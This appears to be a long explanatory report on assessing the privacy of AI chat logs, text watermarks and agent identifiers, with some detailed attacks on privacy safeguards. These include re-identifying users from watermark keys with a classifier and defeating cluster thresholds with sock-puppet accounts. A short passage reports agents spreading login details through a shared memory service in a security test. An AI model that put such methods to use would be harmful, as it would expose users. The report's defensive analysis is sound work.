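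Removing names from the logs protects users, but they can sometimes still be identified from what they typed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names removed, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The danger is smaller with the ChatGPT logs because they go to lawyers under court restrictions, not to the public. But chats are often longer than searches, and people mention their employers, streets and relatives in them.

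### Police and employers

Police can obtain chats by searching a suspect's phone, demanding records from the company, or receiving a report the company makes on its own initiative. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who repeatedly wrote of plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also sent her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats and received eight years' probation.

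The flow in that case is easy to defend because it may have protected someone from violence, but the practice as a whole is harder to judge. OpenAI uses software to detect dangerous conversations, and staff can review them and decide whether to contact the police, but the company has not said how often it makes such reports. It does publish figures on official requests, which led it to disclose data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same period of 2024. An assessor should ask how many reports the company makes to the police, how many of them turn out to be mistaken, and how many accounts it discloses data from after official requests.

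TechSpot also cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

Employers often have easier access than the police. OpenAI gives organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise a tool for exporting their employees' conversations, mainly to meet legal and security requirements. These conversations were outside the New York Times sample, but the employees' own managers may be able to read them. A bank may have to keep records of advice that its staff prepare with a chatbot, but that doesn't mean a line manager should be able to search those records for the word "pregnant". The AI Act's duty to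 inform workers is little help here because it covers only high-risk systems, which would not usually include a general-purpose chatbot for drafting emails.

### How harmless entries combine

People can still infer sensitive facts from a log after its sensitive words are redacted. Suppose an agent books a traveller on the same early train every third Tuesday, moves two of their work meetings to the following week, and orders a soft cotton headscarf. None of these entries mentions health, but together they suggest chemotherapy, which patients often receive in three-week cycles. The inference could harm the traveller even if it is wrong.

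A single deployer that combines its own records in this way is at least visible, and data protection law already covers it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe a less visible problem that they call compositional privacy harm. Such a harm meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful in itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so the harm would not have happened if any one of them had been missing.
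3. The whole chain breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information, and has a real effect on them.

The main example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return. With the survivor's agreement, the chatbot's memory feature is on. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot draws on its memory and leaves out the cancer, but mentions routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. The survivor submits the answers, and the insurer's software raises the risk rating. The legal protection fails even though the chatbot company and the insurer never exchange data.

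Each company's privacy review could miss this, because the chatbot company would check whether its memory store was secure and the insurer would check whether its software treated the answers fairly. If the problem were two badly secured databases, a reviewer could find a fault in either one.

The argument is a legal analysis with a hypothetical example, so it does not show how common such chains are. The first condition is also disputable, because using a confided fear to fill in an insurance form arguably already breaches the rule that companies may use personal data only for compatible purposes. KC and colleagues reply that the chatbot's stated purpose was "personalised assistance", which seems to cover the form. If a regulator insisted on narrower purposes, some of these chains would become ordinary violations.

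The second condition is the most useful to an assessor of logs because breaking one link is enough. If the chatbot could have retrieved health notes only in conversations about health, the questionnaire would have contained no hints. A deployer can likewise label each log entry with the setting it came from and prevent services in other settings from using it. The assessor should trace who is likely to receive a log and what they produce from it, even when another organisation is responsible for the next step.

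Traces can also reach other agents. KC and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left notes in an outside memory service during an internal security test. Agents working on different tasks found the notes, and login details spread from one agent to another. If agents can read old traces, the assessor should treat that as an information flow like any other.

### Recording less and protecting it better

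A deployer can narrow a log one field at a time. For the Lisbon booking, it could keep the date and price, drop the reason for the trip, round the time to the nearest hour, and number the steps to preserve their order. This works for refunds because the deployer knows in advance what a refund dispute involves. It works less well for unfamiliar faults, where a dropped field may be needed to explain what happened.

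Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the main log holds redacted summaries and hashes, and points to fuller records under stricter access rules. Their demonstration software records a hash of each request and response, with a short preview that it can redact. The software should add secret random data before hashing, as AP2 requires, because otherwise anyone could identify a hashed date in 2026 by trying all 365.

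A deployer can also store identities separately from traces. One store lists accounts against random task numbers, and the other holds the traces under those numbers. An engineer can then study wrong bookings without seeing names, and a different employee can look up the accounts when travellers are due refunds. The deployer should use a new number for each task, since a permanent number would let the engineer assemble one traveller's history and perhaps recognise them from it. The deployer still needs to redact a trace that mentions "Mum's operation" and a home address. If one manager can open both stores, the separation mostly guards against accidental rather than deliberate identification.

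Keeping logs for only a short time limits what thieves, managers and litigants can get from them, but the deployer has to be able to delete an entry without making the rest of the log look suspicious. This is difficult with tamper-evident logs, which are meant to reveal deletions.

In Ojewale and colleagues' software, each entry contains a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the deployer changes entry 4 to show a request for 14 May instead of 14 June. The hash of entry 4 no longer matches its contents. If the deployer recomputes that hash, the new one doesn't match the copy in entry 5. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the first mismatch.

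A deployer that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash, or cut off the last few entries. If it sends the latest hash to an outside body every day, it can no longer rewrite earlier days unnoticed, and the outside body learns nothing about travellers from the hash. The chain still can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, and the order of events doesn't establish what caused what.

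A deployer can delete log contents and keep the log tamper-evident if the chain contains only hashes and the contents are stored separately. The deployer computes each hash from the contents plus a secret random number, and deletes the contents and the number when the retention period ends. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that an entry existed and when the deployer made it, but nobody can recover what it contained. The outside body should know the deletion schedule, so that a deployer can't pass off the destruction of evidence as routine deletion.

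### Counting without identifying

For some purposes, totals are enough. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built for this kind of analysis. A language model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details, then software grouped similar summaries into clusters and another model described each cluster. The system discarded clusters that came from too few users and checked the remaining descriptions for identifying details. Analysts could then learn that many people used Claude for web development, for example, without reading their chats.

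Clio relied on instructions to models and on minimum cluster sizes, which reduce the privacy risk but don't give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a system publishes a cluster only if at least 50 users contributed. Someone could open 49 accounts and ask from each one about a rare illness in a particular village. If the cluster appears, at least one other person has asked about it too. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, and removed the accounts. That was a sensible use, but it required tracing clusters back to accounts, so grouping records doesn't by itself make them anonymous.

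Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on what an outsider already knows. A method satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the method that produces the published result, and ε (epsilon) controls how strong the protection is. With ε = 1, including a person can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular traveller is in the data can therefore be at most about 73% sure after seeing the result.

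Suppose 5,000 travellers report a wrong booking, and the deployer counts each of them once. Adding or removing one traveller changes the count by 1. To achieve ε = 1, the deployer adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, and is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. The published figure might be 5,002 or 4,999. An error of that size is negligible for a regulator, but no one can tell from the figure who made a report, so it doesn't help the traveller who wants £320 back.

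If each traveller could add up to 20 reports to the count, keeping the same guarantee would require 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 28. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. If a deployer publishes a fresh count on each of 30 days with ε = 1, the combined ε is up to 30, which would allow a result to be about ten trillion times likelier with a person's data than without it. To keep the total at 1, the deployer could use ε = 1/30 each day, which raises the standard deviation to about 42. That is under 1% of a count of 5,000, but it would make a count of 20 meaningless.

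*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) later applied these ideas to conversations. Its system groups chats with a differentially private method, then chooses keywords for each group from noisy counts. A language model describes each group from the keywords alone, without seeing the chats. The paper compares this system with a version of Clio's approach that lacks the formal guarantee. Methods like this tend to lose rare topics, because noise hides small numbers. That hardly matters for a report on how people use a chatbot, but it could prevent safety staff from finding six people who are planning an attack.

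Differential privacy also protects only what the deployer publishes. Someone still has to hold the original records long enough to count them, and during that time a court could demand them or a thief could steal them. Deleting the records after the count protects them much better than keeping them for further analysis.

### Matching the design to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable design | What it can't do |
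|---|---|---|
| Stop purchases above a user's limit | Real-time check that stores no content | Show later why the check allowed a purchase |
| Settle one traveller's refund | Short tamper-evident record, found by booking reference | Explain why the agent made the mistake |
| Find the cause of a fault | Full traces for a small sample, with a new number for each task and early deletion | Guarantee that a rare fault appears in the sample |
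| Publish how often bookings go wrong | Noisy totals from a random sample | Settle any individual's complaint |
| Detect bias in a hiring agent | Sample of outcomes and age groups without names, kept for longer | Tell a rejected applicant what happened in their case |
| Find someone who ran a scam | Identifiable records for the suspected account, with approval for each request | Recover evidence that the deployer never kept |

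A deployer with several of these purposes should keep several small stores of records. If it puts everything in one log, it will end up keeping every traveller's full trace for years, because the engineers need detail and the bias auditors need records that go back a long time, though neither group asked for both. Separate stores cost more to run, and someone has to check that employees don't copy records between them. For an agent that handles a few restaurant bookings, the refund record and a real-time check may be enough.

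## Assessing watermarks and provenance data

An assessor needs to know before release whether a watermark could ever identify a person, because the provider can't remove it from a text once it's published. For text, that depends mainly on how many keys the provider uses and whom it assigns them to.

### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to hide a signal in the choice of tokens. With a secret key, it works like this:

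1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next.
2. The software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, γ (gamma), often half.
4. The software adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
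5. The model draws the next token at random, favouring higher scores, and the software makes new lists for the token after that.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "grey" and "overcast" would fit. If the model finds them equally likely, only "grey" is green, and δ is 2, then "grey" becomes about seven times as likely as "overcast". But if the sentence is about Newton's *Principia*, the next word has to be "Mathematica", and the bonus changes almost nothing. Text with few free choices, such as computer code, therefore carries a weaker mark. (Claude's own watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which works differently but also depends on a key and the preceding words.)

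A detector doesn't need the model. With the key, it can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and calculate a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

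Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of them exceeded the detection threshold of z = 4. Most of the misses were predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorised.

### Searching a million accounts

Suppose a 200-token letter has 130 green tokens under one account's key. With γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The z-score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about 1.1 times in 100,000, so the score is strong evidence if investigators already suspected the account.

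A watermark match is very weak evidence if it comes from searching every account. If a provider has a million accounts with separate keys, and each key has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of matching a letter written without AI, the letter would match about 11 strangers' accounts. Raising the threshold to 140 green tokens (z ≈ 5.7) lowers the expected number of false matches to about 0.008.

The table shows how many green tokens a 200-token text needs to keep the expected number of false matches below 0.01.

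| Keys tested | Green tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 131 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 148 |

Going from a thousand accounts to a billion raises the threshold by only 17 green tokens, and the marked texts in the 2023 experiment averaged above the billion-account threshold. So a huge number of users doesn't make any one of them hard to find. If the letter did come from one of the accounts, the right key would usually score far above the false matches. People whose text carries no mark from this provider are at most risk of a false accusation, because there is no correct match to outscore the wrong ones.

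Checking more texts also produces more false matches. If a group of universities checked 10,000 unmarked essays against a million keys, even the 140-token threshold would produce about 77 false matches. A 25-token text is too short to meet the 0.01 standard even if every token is green. An unmarked text of that length has about a 1 in 34 million chance of being all green under any one key, so checking it against a million keys would produce an expected 0.03 false matches.

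These figures rest on several approximations:

- **A smooth curve replaces a count.** The calculation uses the normal distribution. The exact binomial calculation gives about 13 false matches at 130 tokens instead of 11, and almost the same figure at 140. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that the z-score leads to more false positives than expected.
- **Each token is an independent coin toss.** Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.
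- **The keys produce unrelated lists.** The expected number of false matches is the same even if keys overlap, but the chance of getting at least one is not.

A low false match rate also doesn't show how many marked texts the detector misses. *BiMark* (2025) notes that misses depend on how freely the model could choose its words.

### What a mark can carry

A zero-bit watermark that uses one shared key shows only that the provider's model was probably involved. Anthropic describes its own watermark this way, and says that neither the mark nor its key can identify a user, an organisation or a chat.

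Even a short message in a multi-bit watermark can identify someone. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million accounts its own number (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), but they could also hold a model version and a month. An assessor should ask what every bit means, because the label "multi-bit" doesn't show whether the watermark identifies anyone.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file instead of a pattern hidden in its content. The main standard, C2PA, lets a provider record how an image was made and add a digital signature that anyone can check with the provider's public key. The check shows who issued the note and whether anyone has changed it, so it has no equivalent of the 11 false matches. However, the note can get separated from the file, and text pasted into an email has nowhere to carry one. Anyone with a C2PA tool can also read the note, so a name in it is effectively public.

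Provenance data can identify a user even if it doesn't include a name. Suppose an image's metadata gives its creation time as 14:03:27. If only one account made an image in that second, anyone who can see the provider's log can use the time to find that account. Recording only the date would make this much harder.

None of these marks establishes who wrote something. A translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that even proofreading may leave a detectable mark, though Anthropic says light corrections often leave too little to detect. If an aid worker used an AI to translate a refugee's testimony, a mark tied to accounts would point to the aid worker, whom investigators could mistake for the author.

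### The monitoring experiments

Aremu and colleagues tested twelve zero-bit methods, nine for text and three for images, with up to 16 simulated accounts. Every account used the same prompts, so nobody could identify an account by its subject matter.

In the first experiment, the observer had all the keys and detectors, and identified the right account at least 96% of the time with every method. If the highest score was below the threshold for its key, the observer gave no answer, which counted as a failure.

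The thresholds allowed each key to match 1% of outputs made under other keys. That is tolerable with 16 keys, but at the same rate a search of a million keys would produce about 10,000 false matches. A provider would need much stricter thresholds, so the 96% is not a measure of accuracy for a search across a real service. The calculations in the table of green tokens suggest that a large search could still work on long, unedited text, but nobody in this study tested one.

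In the second experiment, an outside observer with no keys or detectors trained a classifier on outputs from known accounts, then used it to identify the source of new ones. Aremu and colleagues tried this with the green-list method for text and Tree-Ring for images. With 16 accounts and up to 4,000 labelled outputs from each, the classifier was right for 73.0% of texts and 91.0% of images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

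Two controls tested whether the watermark was responsible. Accuracy fell to near chance both when the outputs had no watermark and when all the accounts shared one key, so the classifier must have been learning the differences between keys.

The outsider needed a lot of labelled texts. With only 100 per account, accuracy was 11.3%. A blogger who published ten marked texts a day would take over a year to reach 4,000. Aremu and colleagues don't claim that typical users publish that much. A news site or a company that posts thousands of AI-written product descriptions is a more realistic target.

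An outsider may also want to know only whether one particular person wrote something, such as whether an employee with a public blog wrote an anonymous complaint. In a test of one target against 15 other accounts, the classifier identified all 100 of the target's texts but also wrongly attributed to the target 48 of the other accounts' 1,500 texts, or 3.2%. Suppose the target wrote 100 of the 100,000 posts on a forum. At the same rates, the classifier would flag about 3,300 posts, and only 3% of them would be the target's, so an employer who treated a flag as proof would usually accuse the wrong person.

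Aremu and colleagues state further limits. They didn't test whether outsiders could still identify accounts after someone had edited or summarised the text. The green-list method used only one previous token to make each list, and they didn't try other settings. For Tree-Ring, the accounts differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern as well as in their random seeds, so the 91.0% may not apply to a provider that changes only the seeds. The outsider results cover one text method and one image method, too few to describe watermarks in general.

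Watermarks can identify a user even after the provider's logs expire. If a provider deletes a user's chats after 30 days but keeps the list of watermark keys, a letter from one of those chats can still identify the account years later, so the promise to delete protects the user less than they probably thought. Some people object that watermarks add nothing because providers already log every request. Aremu and colleagues reply that those logs aren't attached to the text. The objection has some force while the provider still has its logs, since it could search them for a published passage, but much less after they expire.

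Under European law, the purpose of watermarks is not to attribute content to an account, so a provider that wants account keys needs to justify them separately. Some argue that watermarks are for attribution, and Aremu and colleagues accept this defence for authorised investigations.

A more technical objection is that some watermarks are undetectable without the key, so outsiders could learn nothing from them. Aremu and colleagues expect such designs to make it harder for outsiders to identify accounts, but haven't tested this. An observer with the keys could still do so.

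### The EU Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that people can detect that the content is artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. It concerns whether AI made the content, and a watermark key shared by all users can show that as well as a separate key for each user.

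The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic. Signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but the watermark alone is enough for free-form text.

Several of the Code's rules protect privacy. The Code encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata, or to store it separately if it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. This advice is optional, however, and doesn't cover the message in a multi-bit watermark. The Code also says that it creates no general commitment to log prompts, so a provider can't use it to justify keeping them. Logging outputs is optional, and signatories that do it must limit how long they keep the logs.

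Under the Code, signatories that run a detection service must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. This protects a journalist who checks a leaked memo. The person who submitted the content can still keep the result, and the Code lets them download a signed copy. A signed result is useful evidence in a dispute, but someone who collects hundreds of results can also use them to build a profile.

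Law enforcement authorities, regulators, journalists, researchers and some others get free access with no limit on the number of requests. What the police can learn from that access depends on the keys. Suppose an officer submits 500 posts from 20 pseudonymous accounts on several forums:

- **With one shared key,** the officer learns which posts a model probably helped to write. This reveals something about each pseudonym's habits but gives no reason to think that any two belong to the same person.
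- **With a key for each account and a yes-or-no answer,** the officer learns the same thing. The provider, however, can see which accounts matched.
- **With a key for each account and an answer that includes the matching key,** the officer can sort the posts by key and may find that four of the pseudonyms share an account. One request for the list of keys would then connect all four to that account's holder.

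The Code makes the last outcome more likely than it should be. Under its rule on results, providers will include in the detection result any additional information that a watermark or metadata contains. This would cover an account number in a multi-bit watermark, but it is less clear whether the identity of a matching zero-bit key counts as information in the watermark. EU data protection law still applies and would give the provider grounds to withhold either one, but a provider that never links the mark to an account has no account information to withhold.

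Signatories may offer the detector as an online service, downloadable software or a public specification. If the software contains a separate key for each account, its users may be able to test the keys one by one, even if it displays only yes or no. An assessor should reject account keys in any detector that leaves the provider's servers.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including law enforcement. The Code allows this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks. The Code does not regulate how providers assign keys to accounts, although that choice largely determines what the police can learn.

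### California's AI Transparency Act

California's Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The legislature then rewrote much of it in SB 1000, which has applied since 30 September 2026. SB 1000 covers images, video and audio but not text, so a watermarked letter falls under the European rules, not California's.

Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free tool for reading it. The original Act prohibited the tool from revealing "personal provenance data". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explained that this meant personal information, or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably link to a particular user.

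SB 1000 removed that term. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the replacement as a general ban on revealing personal information unless the person it concerns expressly consents. That person must first be warned that the information will become permanent and can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. The provider also can't collect, keep or sell personal information from the tool's users or the content they check, except as strictly necessary to comply with the Act.

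It is unclear whether this change weakens the protection. The new wording no longer mentions device and service information separately, but California's general privacy law defines personal information broadly enough to include many identifiers that can be linked to a person. A court may have to decide whether an account's watermark key counts as personal information.

The hidden disclosure must also contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, doesn't specify what the identifier must identify. If the provider uses the same number for every image from an account, anyone who finds two of those images can tell that they came from the same user. An assessor should insist on a new random number for each image, so that nobody can link images by their numbers alone, and ask whether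 the provider keeps a list that connects the numbers to accounts.

The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the European working group as saying that their marking rules align with California's. The rules do broadly align on what providers must mark, except for text. But California expressly prohibits a tool from revealing personal information without consent, while the European Code requires providers to report additional information in a mark and relies on general data protection law to prevent such disclosures. A provider that operates in both places could apply California's ban everywhere, including to text.

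TechInformed reports that the Act's duties will extend to large online platforms and sites that host AI models on 1 January 2027, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices on 1 January 2028. Camera metadata needs particular care, because a serial number repeated in every photograph could link a person's holiday pictures to their anonymous photographs of a protest.

### Choosing how to assign keys

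Aremu and colleagues tested only shared and per-account keys, so the entries for group and rotating keys in this table are predictions.

| Arrangement | What someone with the detector and key list learns | What an outsider might learn | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | The provider's model was probably involved | Nothing that separates accounts | Any link from the text to an account |
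| One key per group | Which group the account belongs to | The group, given enough samples | A link to one account, unless they have other evidence |
| One key per account, replaced monthly | The account, for as long as old key lists exist | Little, unless the account publishes heavily within a month | Links for older texts, once the provider destroys the old lists |
| One permanent key per account | The account, at any time | The account, given enough samples | Nothing |

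A shared key should be the default because it is enough for Article 50 and reveals the least. It also makes the detector more reliable. If a provider had a million account keys and kept the threshold at 130 green tokens out of 200, almost every human-written text would match at least one key and be labelled AI-generated. Raising the threshold to 140 would solve that problem, but the detector would then miss more of the texts that the model wrote.

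Group keys are useful if a company needs to check which texts came from its own staff. The group has to be large, since a key for a firm of three people almost identifies the individual writer. Even in a group of 1,000 accounts, a letter can identify its writer if it describes a town where only one of the account holders lives.

Reshuffling account groups when rotating watermark keys can make users easier to identify. Suppose a provider divides a million accounts into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and reshuffles them every month. Someone with the group lists finds two posts from different months on the same anonymous blog. Either post alone would narrow the author to 1,000 accounts, but on average only one other account will have shared both groups with the blogger. The provider should change the keys but keep the groups the same.

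Rotation also increases the number of keys to search. Checking an undated text against a year of monthly keys for a million accounts means testing 12 million keys. Requiring 130 green tokens for a match would produce about 132 false matches, and keeping the expected number below 0.01 would take about 143 green tokens. Rotation protects users only if the provider destroys the records that connect old keys to accounts, or keeps them from whoever is searching.

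With permanent account keys, police may be able to trace a scammer's letters after the provider's logs have expired. But the provider would have to mark every honest user's writing for years in case it needed to trace a few criminals. A narrower option is to use the shared key by default and give an account its own key only after a court has authorised it. Like a wiretap, this would cover only texts written afterwards, and the provider could no longer promise that its watermark never identifies anyone. But most users' published writing would remain unconnected to their accounts.

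### Checking what a provider says about its keys

Users usually have to trust what a provider says about how it assigns keys. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm a much simpler claim from the outside, that Claude models carry a watermark at all. A published test run in ten initial configurations never detected a watermark on a model that Anthropic says is marked, although the same test worked on a smaller model with a known watermark.

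A redesigned test did find a suspicious pattern in the marked Claude model and not in two others that were presumably unmarked. But the marked model refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some versions of the question more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, and one of them then showed a similar pattern without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how its keys change over time, and if outsiders struggle to establish that a watermark exists, they have little chance of finding out how many keys it uses.

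An assessor with the provider's cooperation can do better. The assessor could, for example, adapt Aremu and colleagues' outsider experiment by opening several test accounts, giving them all the same prompts and training a classifier to tell their outputs apart. Each account should produce thousands of texts, because the classifier in the original experiment barely beat guessing when it had only 100 per account, even though the keys were different. Few ordinary users would publish that much, but an assessor can generate it.

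If the classifier succeeds, something in the text differs between accounts, and the provider has to explain what. If it fails, the accounts may share a key, or they may have separate keys that leave no pattern a classifier can learn. To find out which, the assessor needs to check whether the code that chooses the key uses the account number.

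## Assessing agent identifiers

An agent identifier labels an agent's actions, unlike a watermark, which labels what an AI system writes. Every shop, bank and website the agent deals with can keep a copy of the identifier. Anyone who compares those copies may be able to follow the agent's user from one service to the next, so an assessor has to consider what each service learns as well as what the deployer learns.

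### Four design questions

Chan and colleagues first ask which outputs should carry the identifier. A deployer could attach one to everything an agent sends, or only to significant acts such as purchases. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from no identifier to one per session, one per request and one per message. More frequent identifiers let an investigator attribute more of the agent's actions, but they also give each service a longer series of records that it can link.

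The designer also has to decide who sees the identifier. When an agent pays for something, the shop, the bank and the payment service might all receive it, or only one of them might. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a data breach could later expose identifiers to the public, and a legal investigation could expose them to a government.

The designer must choose how specific the identifier is. An identifier that points to a particular agent makes incidents easier to investigate, but it also makes users easier to track.

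An agent card can include the user's goals, the people responsible for the agent, the underlying system's test results and past incidents, and whether a user or another agent started this one. A shop that wants to turn away insecure agents needs only the information about the system. The user's goals are much more revealing. They could show a bookshop that the same agent is also looking for a divorce lawyer, which the shop has no reason to know. A deployer should keep such details off the card, or store them where only an approved investigator can read them.

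An agent identifier is useful only if it is genuine, and any program can put a well-known agent's name in its requests. An attacker might alter an identifier in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. A signature prevents reuse only if it covers the particular request. Even then, a user can lend an agent to someone else, and a thief can steal its keys, so investigators shouldn't treat a valid identifier as conclusive evidence against the agent's owner.

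### From a label to a named person

Suppose someone uses an agent to buy £300 headphones with a stolen card, and the cardholder notices the charge. The table shows what different identifiers would reveal if the shop shared its record of the order.

| Identifier | The shop learns | The cardholder learns | An investigator learns | Services that pool records learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying "AI agent" | Software placed the order, if the label is true | The same | Nothing about whose agent it was | Which orders came from agents |
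| Deployer certificate | Which company ran the agent | Where to complain | Which company to ask about the order | How much traffic each deployer sends |
| Pairwise pseudonym | Whether this customer has bought here before | A reference to quote in a complaint | The customer's orders at this shop, and the account if the deployer looks it up | Nothing from the pseudonyms alone |
| Persistent agent identifier | The agent's history here | A reference that other victims may recognise | Every cooperating service the agent has used | A profile of the agent across services |
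| Persistent identifier with a verified name | The user's name | The name of the registered user, who may not be the thief | The same name, without asking the deployer | A profile of a named person |

The deployer certificate can be enough to trace an order to an account. The shop can give the deployer the order number and the time, and the deployer can find the account in its own logs. This fails if the deployer has deleted the logs or refuses to help, and it doesn't work at all for people who run agents on their own computers. In other cases, the more specific identifiers mostly save the investigator time.

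Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this in an example about scam phone calls. A user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and each calls victims. The telephone company records the sub-agents' identifiers, and police follow the links between them back to the original agent. Without identifiers, police could still trace network addresses through internet providers, but this would take longer.

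An agent's activity is easiest to link across services when it uses the same identifier everywhere. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes giving each agent a random identifier that would work across registries and shops. The identifier reveals nothing about the user by itself, but services could use it to match their records, as they can with a card number.

Services may be able to link an agent's records even when the user's name is hidden. In July 2026, He and colleagues described a national identity system they had helped build in China, which was due to launch in the third quarter of that year. An agent in this system can prove that it belongs to a verified person or organisation without revealing which one. But its public identifier is the same for every service. He and colleagues accept that services could use this identifier to build a profile of the agent, and that the agent's activity may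 reveal whose it is, for example if it books one household's appointments. An assessor therefore needs to check separately whether services can learn the user's name and whether they can link the agent's records.

### A delegated booking, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. In a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, recommends using it to issue credentials that name the user and the agent separately. A hotel booking could work like this:

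1. **The user authorises the agent.** The user logs in and approves one hotel booking in Porto for up to £200.
2. **A server issues a credential.** The credential is a signed token with one field for the user and another for the agent, along with the limits and an expiry time. The user's field can contain a pseudonym that only this hotel receives.
3. **The agent delegates the payment.** It asks the server for a narrower token, which allows a payment agent to pay this hotel up to £200 and do nothing else.
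4. **The hotel verifies the tokens.** It checks the server's signature, the limits and the expiry time. It also checks that each sender holds a secret key matching its token, so that a thief can't use a copied token. It then stores the token numbers with the booking.
5. **An investigator finds the responsible party.** Suppose the guest arrives in May and the booking is for June. The hotel gives the token number to the server's operator, who finds the account and the deployer. The token allowed the booking, but the deployer's record shows that the user had asked for May, so the deployer probably owes the refund.

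Many services can't yet do the last step. South reports that they often log an agent's request as if the user had made it personally, which makes it hard to tell a person's mistake from an agent's. The problem is worst with agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, because they look like ordinary visitors to the website.

Cancelling a credential is also difficult. Some kinds of token let an agent create a version with narrower permissions for another agent without contacting the server. This is faster, but a user's cancellation may not reach every agent further down the chain. Limiting the number of times a token can be used, for example to one booking, reduces the damage if the cancellation arrives late.

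It is better for the server to enforce the limits automatically and contact the user's phone only when the agent's next step would exceed them. If users had to approve every step, they would be likely to agree without thinking, as they do with browser cookies.

### What is in use and what is proposed

Companies can already use OAuth to control agents on their internal systems. South found that it works well there, because one organisation runs the login server and sets the rules, but it may fall short when agents deal with other organisations. Microsoft, Okta and others also sell products for managing agents' identities, though these don't work well together.

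Some websites verify who sent a bot's request by checking its signature. The company that runs the bot publishes a public key at a standard web address, and each signed request includes a pointer to that address so the website can fetch the key. The online explainer *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, among the companies that verify these signatures.

A signed request works as a deployer certificate if the company uses the same key for all its customers, because the signature then identifies the company and not the user. If the company gave each customer a separate key, as a provider can with watermarks, every website the agent contacted would receive a persistent identifier for that customer. An assessor should ask how the deployer assigns its signing keys.

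The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had planned to finish the specification for these signatures by the end of April 2026. The specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a draft in September. A related IETF proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let the company publish a bot's purpose and expected number of requests. That would help a website decide whether to admit the bot without learning anything about its users.

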